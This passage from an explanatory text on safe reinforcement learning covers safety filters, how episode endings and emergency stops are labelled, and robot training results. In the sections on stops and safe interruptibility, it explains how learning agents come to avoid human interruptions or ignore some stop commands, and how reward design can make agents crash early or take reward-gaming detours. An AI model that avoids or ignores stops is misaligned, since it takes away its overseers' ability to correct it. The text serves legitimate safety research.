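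The filter needs the carriage's position, speed and braking strength. It keeps the agent out of every state from which the brake could not prevent a crash. At 5 cm from the end stop, it rules out speeds above 0.71 m/s. A cautious engineer might assume a braking strength of only 2.5 m/s², which lowers the permitted speed there to 0.5 m/s. The agent then learns nothing about the speeds in between, although they are safe. If the engineer overestimates the brake, the filter allows actions that end in a crash. A wrong estimate of braking strength has the same two effects as a wrong slope in SafeOpt.

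A filter can also make it harder to move away from danger. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in ATACOM, a safety layer that reshapes actions near a limit. The original version weakened movement away from the limit as well as towards it, so an agent near the limit had difficulty leaving. The paper's new version weakens only movement towards the limit. ATACOM requires equations for the constraints and for the machine's motion, although an extension can learn the constraints from data.

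### How a filter changes the data

Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate, but a simple filter makes the carriage coast instead, and the step earns a reward of 3. Because the proposed action differs from the one the machine carried out, the program can record this step in several ways.

| What the program records | Value learned for accelerating | Value learned for coasting |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 3 | 3 |
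| The action carried out | An extrapolation from other states | 3 |
| The proposed action, with a penalty of 2 for the replacement | 1 | 3 |

If the program records the proposed action, the data describe the machine and filter together. Accelerating appears as good as coasting, so the agent does not learn to stop proposing it. The policy may work well while the filter is on but could crash the carriage without it.

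If the program records the action carried out, the data correctly describe the machine. But they contain no examples of accelerating near the end stop, just as the motor drive's log has no cost for gain 8. The agent may expect a high reward for accelerating there because it worked well in the middle of the track. The data also break the assumption of some learning algorithms that every recorded action came from the current policy.

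The agent learns from the penalty to coast by itself. But if the penalty is too large, it can keep the agent away from useful states near the limit, as a fixed penalty for crashes can.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared several ways of including a safety filter in training, using a simulated and a real Crazyflie, a small drone. Adding the filter only after training often makes the controller perform worse, because the policy has not learned to work with it. Training with the filter improved performance.

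A filter does not necessarily lower the final reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that the agent can still reach the best safe performance if the filter is permissive enough. For the carriage, a filter with the correct braking strength would meet this condition, but the cautious filter would not if the best policy passes the 5 cm mark at 0.6 m/s. In the paper's experiments, agents with a filter performed their tasks at least as well as unconstrained agents, and the filter prevented violations during training. On one task, CPO earned a much lower reward with the same amount of training.

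### Recent robot results

Many robot policies now learn in simulation before running on the real machine, so constraint violations during training damage nothing. The simulator randomly varies quantities such as friction and delays so that the policy can cope with differences between simulation and reality.

Mestres and colleagues used this approach for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone. In simulation, they measured the share of episodes with at least one violation. When the humanoid learned to walk, their method had far fewer such episodes than PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. When it learned to squat, the method was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and earned nearly the same reward. It was also safer than CPO and earned more reward. PPO with a safety penalty did about as well as the new method, but only with the right penalty, which depended on the task.

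For the drone, the method kept the violation rate low throughout training, while PPO had more violations but earned more reward. PPO already included safety penalties in this test, and increasing them made its training unstable. The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the real drone avoided moving obstacles. These tests show that the trained policies can work on hardware, but not how many violations would have occurred if the robots had learned there.

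Magliano and colleagues compared their safety layer with SAC, a standard unconstrained algorithm, in three settings of simulated air hockey and drone navigation. In two, SAC's final policy broke the constraints and gained some performance by doing so. The safety layer kept violations close to zero throughout training, with similar final performance. On a more complex simulated arm, SAC failed to learn the task, while the agent with the safety layer succeeded. Faster movements of the arm may have caused small violations, because the layer's model left out the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

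*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) adds the filter only when the finished policy runs. According to the paper, strict constraints during training can restrict exploration and slow learning, and a separate filter lets engineers change the limits later. In tests that included a real Kinova robot arm and a real Unitree H1 humanoid, the filter substantially reduced constraint violations and failures that could damage the hardware, but it also reduced task performance somewhat.

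This approach suits robots with a good simulator, where the agent can explore dangerous states without risk. An agent that has to learn on the machine itself needs protection from the first episode. Magliano and colleagues report that the original ATACOM has already made it possible to fine-tune an air hockey policy on a real robot. They name learning such complex real-world tasks quickly from scratch as a goal for future work.

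## What a learning agent infers from episodes that end early

On a real machine, crashes, time limits and emergency stops cut many episodes short. For each of these episodes, the program records whether any reward could have followed. This yes-or-no label can have a larger effect on what the agent learns than the reward for the last step.

### How an ending enters the value update

Most learning algorithms estimate the *value* of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. After each step, the program moves its estimate for the old state towards the target

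y = r + γ V(s′),

where r is the reward for the step and V(s′) is the estimated value of the new state. Using one estimate to update another in this way is known as *bootstrapping*. If no reward can follow, the new state is *terminal* and the target is just r.

Suppose the carriage earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps running, and the discount is 0.99. If it can run forever, the value of its state is

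1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

If hitting the end stop wrecks the carriage, no reward can follow, so the right target for the last step is 1. But if the program ends the episode after 200 steps just to start a new one, the carriage could have kept running. This is a *truncation*, and the right target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that labels it as terminal wrongly uses a target of 1.

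*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a common mistake to treat a time limit as a real ending, which leaves all later reward out of the final step's target. If the state contains no clue to the time left, these wrong targets mix with the right ones and lower the estimate everywhere. For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step in a task with no natural end, and the discount factor is 0.99. The correct value is 100. With a limit of 200 steps, one update in 200 uses the wrong target, and the estimate settles at about 67. With a limit of 50 steps, it settles at about 34.

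Their remedy is to bootstrap whenever something other than the environment ended the episode. With this change, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports that bootstrapping at time limits significantly improved results, especially for two simulated robots that often reached the limit.

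When the time limit is part of the task, the terminal label is correct, but the agent needs the remaining time as an input. When Pardo and colleagues gave the hopping robot this input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This works in a 300-step race but would be a bad policy for a robot that has to keep going.

Bootstrapping is only as accurate as the estimate V(s′). When a time limit ends an episode, other episodes have usually passed through the same state and continued, so the agent has data on what follows. If a cutout stops every episode that reaches a certain state, the agent has no such data, and its estimate of that state's value is an extrapolation, like the cost at gain 8 in the motor drive.

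### When crashing early scores best

Now suppose the carriage has to reach a target position and loses 1 point per step. A crash at step 3 scores −3, while reaching the target at step 20 scores −20. Without discounting, crashing scores higher unless it carries an extra penalty of more than 17. If the only successful route takes 40 steps, the penalty has to exceed 37, so the engineer needs a rough estimate of how long success takes to set the penalty.

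A reward for success helps deter early crashes, but not always at the start of training. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a robot receives 10 points for completing its task and loses 0.05 at every other step. Success at step 20 therefore scores 9.05, while a crash at step 3 with no added penalty scores −0.15. But an agent that succeeds in only one of a hundred 100-step episodes averages −4.9, so until it improves, it would score better by crashing early.

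If the agent is rewarded for each step it survives, the bias reverses. At +1 per step, a crash at step 3 scores 3 and reaching the target at step 20 scores 20, but moving back and forth for 1,000 steps scores 1,000. The agent then learns to avoid the target as well as the crash, because both end the episode.

Designers can introduce this bias unintentionally. In *imitation learning*, the agent learns from demonstrations instead of a given reward. One approach trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's steps from the demonstrator's, and rewards steps that look like the demonstrator's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that one common formula for this reward encourages long episodes because it never gives negative rewards, while another encourages short episodes because it gives only negative ones.

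In a test with an untrained classifier, the first formula gave every step the same positive reward. A simulated hopping robot still reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. A good score can therefore come from the sign of the reward rather than from what the classifier has learned.

In the paper's small example, the demonstrator goes from A to B and then to the goal, while an agent returns from B to A once before finishing. The classifier gives a reward of 0.30 for each step from A to B, 0.48 for the step to the goal and almost 0 for the step back. With a discount of 0.99, the direct route earns 0.77 in total and the detour earns 1.06, so the agent prefers the detour.

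The correction changes what happens after the ending. By convention, a finished episode enters an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves and which earns 0 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues let the classifier learn this reward too. If it is rₐ per step, the value at the final step becomes

r + γ rₐ / (1 − γ) = r + 99 rₐ.

The direct route reaches the absorbing state two steps sooner than the detour, so any rₐ above 0.15 makes the direct route better. In tests with a simulated robot arm that had to reach for or push blocks, an agent with the positive reward and no correction failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. With the correction, the agent quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

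The method uses the same absorbing state for every ending. This removes the bias towards long or short episodes, but the agent can then tell a crash from a success only by the rewards before the ending.

### Ending the episode when the safety allowance runs out

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) deliberately end episodes early in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. They start from a constrained decision process, which limits the safety cost an agent may accumulate. As soon as the agent exceeds that limit, they end the episode and give it a termination reward.

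They proved that if the termination reward is low enough, the best policy in this new process is also the best one within the allowance. Suppose the best policy within the allowance earns 60, while another collects 75 before exceeding it. Any termination reward below −15 makes the first policy better. The calculation is the same as for the crash penalty of 17.

Early termination simplifies learning because it removes the separate constraint, so any standard algorithm can solve the problem without adjusting a penalty for unsafe steps. The agent also doesn't have to learn how to act after a violation. In simulated walking tasks, agents learned to walk when a fall ended the episode, but not when the episode continued.

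The paper quantifies the second advantage for a special case with finitely many states, where an agent that enters an invalid state can never return to a valid one. If 400 of 1,000 states are invalid, the worst-case reward lost during learning is at least 1.66 times as large without early termination. The theory covers only machines without randomness. If random disturbances make every policy fail occasionally, a very low termination reward favours the policy that fails least, however little it earns. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with lower termination rewards committed fewer violations but earned less reward.

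When an episode ends at a violation, the agent collects no data on what would have followed, including any safe states it would have reached. Sun and colleagues call this *limited state visitation*. The problem is worst when every episode starts at the same place, because the agent then mostly sees the area around it. Starting episodes at random positions reduces the problem, but a real machine may not allow that.

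Their own remedy is a network that summarises the last few steps and helps the policy generalise to states it has rarely seen. They tested it on mazes in which stepping into lava ended the episode. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded.

| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, a standard algorithm | 2 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 3 | 1 |
| Early termination with the summary network | 10 | 8 |

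The last row combines two changes, so the table does not show how much early termination contributed by itself. Early termination also does not make training safe, because the agent may need thousands of episodes, even if each one ends at its first violation.

In several other tests, the team set the allowance to zero even though the task permitted some violations. This worked well in those tests, but their appendix describes a case where it cannot work. The agent starts inside a ring of costly ground, and the allowance permits one crossing. With an allowance of zero, every episode that reaches the ring ends there, so the agent never learns how to behave outside it. SafeOpt has the same difficulty reaching safe settings beyond an unsafe gap.

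### How to label an emergency stop

When a person or a monitoring program stops the machine, the machine is usually intact and could have continued. The engineer can label the stop as terminal, a truncation, or a truncation with a penalty. Suppose again that the carriage receives a reward of 1 per step and that the value of continuing is 100.

| Label for the stop | Target | Effect on the agent |
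|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 1 | Avoids stops at almost any price |
| Truncation | 100 | Learns nothing from the stop |
| Truncation with a cost of 10 | 90 | Avoids a stop if that costs less than 10 in reward |

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) recommend the third label. Their method starts from a policy learned from demonstrations, subtracts 1 for each stop, and penalises the agent for moving away from the original policy.

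To isolate the effect of the label, they set the penalty for a stop to zero on a simulated lunar lander, so the agent had no reason to change its policy. But when the program labelled stops as terminal, the label alone acted as a penalty large enough to outweigh the agent's other incentives. The agent learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed.

An agent can also learn to avoid stops without learning the task. When the supervisor stopped the lander for descending too fast near the ground, an agent that learned only to avoid stops kept away from the ground, while one that also stayed close to its original policy learned to land.

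False stops do more damage than missed ones. When the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop, the agent still landed successfully 95% of the time. When false stops would have interrupted 99% of good episodes, success fell to 61%. Both errors weaken the signal, but a false stop also removes the rest of the episode from the data. The supervisor in these experiments was a program, and human supervisors are less consistent.

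People also tend to stop the runs that look worst, which is informative censoring. The agent then sees mostly good continuations from a state and overestimates its value. If the stops are labelled as truncations, this overestimate enters the training targets for the stopped runs. A penalty for stopping can offset the error, but only if the engineer knows roughly how many stopped runs would have failed.

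In recent work on robots, a human operator takes over and steers the robot out of trouble instead of ending the episode. The mistake usually happens some time before the takeover, so *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the last few steps before it, with the largest penalty on the final step. To keep these penalties from outweighing the reward for success, it applies them only to the first few takeovers in each episode.

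The timing of a penalty can greatly affect how well a robot learns a task. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to erase a whiteboard. With a long planning horizon, it succeeded in 50% of trials when the penalty came at the start of the operator's takeover, and in 65% when it came after the operator had adjusted to the robot's position. According to the paper, the earlier penalty caused the operator's first adjusting movements to count as part of the recovery. This was a single task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

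A takeover also depends on the operator's habits. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a model to predict takeovers but uses its predictions only to choose actions, not to compute value targets, so a nervous operator does not directly lower the estimated value of a good state. *Q-OIL* (2026) examined real corrections and found that they were often not the best actions. It therefore treats them as suggestions to explore, and prevents the bonus for following them from spreading to states without a takeover.

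### Which learning rules ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked when an agent can learn its task as if nobody would interrupt it again. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so the robot gets no reward. The average reward for carrying boxes is then 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the owner wanted it to go out.

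They model an interruption as a forced action, not as the end of an episode. Its effect depends on the learning rule. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated value of taking action a in state s. *Q-learning* uses the target

r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

while *Sarsa* uses

r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next.

Suppose the carriage earns 1 for a step and arrives in a state where accelerating is worth 100 and braking is worth 40. If an operator forces it to brake, the Q-learning target is still 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but the Sarsa target is 1 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6. If the operator intervenes on half the visits, the Sarsa targets average 70.3, and the agent may learn to avoid that state.

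Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually learns the best uninterrupted policy and that Sarsa may not. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by calculating the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the question to several agents that learn at the same time.

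The proof requires a finite number of states, rewards with fixed limits, and updates that shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must be able to get from every state to every other, which excludes a crash that wrecks the machine. It must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while gradually shifting toward the action that looks best.

The agent has to ignore some interruptions so that they don't block this exploration, although the share it ignores shrinks towards zero. Under one schedule that meets the conditions, an agent using the largest constant the paper permits would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. A smaller constant lowers that share but slows exploration. On a machine that a single failure could destroy, the stop button has to work every time, so the proof no longer applies to the states that the button keeps the agent from reaching.

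The result also depends on what the program records. If it labels the interruption as terminal, the Q-learning target drops from 100 to 1, and the agent learns to avoid interruptions. The program must also credit the outcome to the forced action rather than the one the agent proposed. The proof covers agents that store a separate value for every state and action, but not agents that use neural networks. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can have the same property.

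### Collisions and resets on robots

A training program can end the value calculation at a collision without ending the episode. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* for robots that learn to drive to a goal in simulation. After a first collision, the program labels the step as terminal but leaves the robot where it is, so the robot can try the same obstacles again. The program resets the scene only after a second collision, or when the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time.

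In ten training runs per method, this raised the average success rate from 93% to 96% in the training scene and from 74% to 80% in a new one. The agents also needed at least 37% fewer steps to reach success rates of 50%, 70% and 80%. The extra attempts provided data on narrow passages that was lost with immediate resets. But when the program allowed 50 collisions per episode, the success rate stayed below that of immediate resets throughout training, probably because a stuck robot filled the data with nearly identical collisions.

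The team then ran the trained policies on two wheeled robots and one legged robot. The new policies reached their goals in four cluttered rooms, while those trained with immediate resets got stuck or hit something. These were demonstrations rather than repeated trials, so they do not give a success rate on hardware.

The terminal label suited this task because any collision counted as a failure in the final test. The same label is wrong for a small race car that can back away from a wall and continue. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) calls the value lost by treating the collision as terminal a *hidden collision penalty*, because it appears nowhere in the reward. Its method instead discounts the value after recovery by the time the recovery took.

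Suppose the car makes 20 decisions per second, the discount factor is 0.99 and the value after recovery is 100. The table shows how much value each treatment subtracts for the interruption, in addition to any collision penalty in the reward.

| Treatment of the collision | Recovery takes 1 second | Recovery takes 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 100 | 100 |
| Truncation that ignores recovery time | 0 | 0 |
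| Discount by recovery time | 18 | 45 |

Labeling a collision as terminal overstates the true loss most when recovery is fast, which is when collisions matter least. The excessive penalty also reduces coverage, because it keeps the agent away from the fastest line around the track, which runs close to the walls. On a real one-tenth-scale car, ReBound learned to drive substantially faster than agents trained with the usual labels, without manual resets. A separate controller handled each recovery, and the method assumes that collisions damage neither the car nor the track.

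Resets also determine which states the agent sees. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), resetting an agent at random times made it learn faster in simulated grids. Resetting it at fixed intervals helped when the rate was low or intermediate, but very frequent resets often interrupted the agent before it could reach the goal.

Letting the agent decide when to reset gives mixed results. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that a larger penalty for resetting generally led to fewer resets. On some simulated robots, agents learned better when they controlled the resets, but on a simulated humanoid every algorithm did considerably worse than with predefined resets.

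An episode that continues for too long can also stop producing useful data. In *CRONOS* (2026), a robot arm worked through a series of tasks with few resets. The objects gradually spread out until some were beyond its reach, and every later attempt earned zero reward. A simple rule that reset the scene whenever an object fell off the table or left the robot's reach worked better than training the robot to put the objects back, because the robot could also lose objects during that training.
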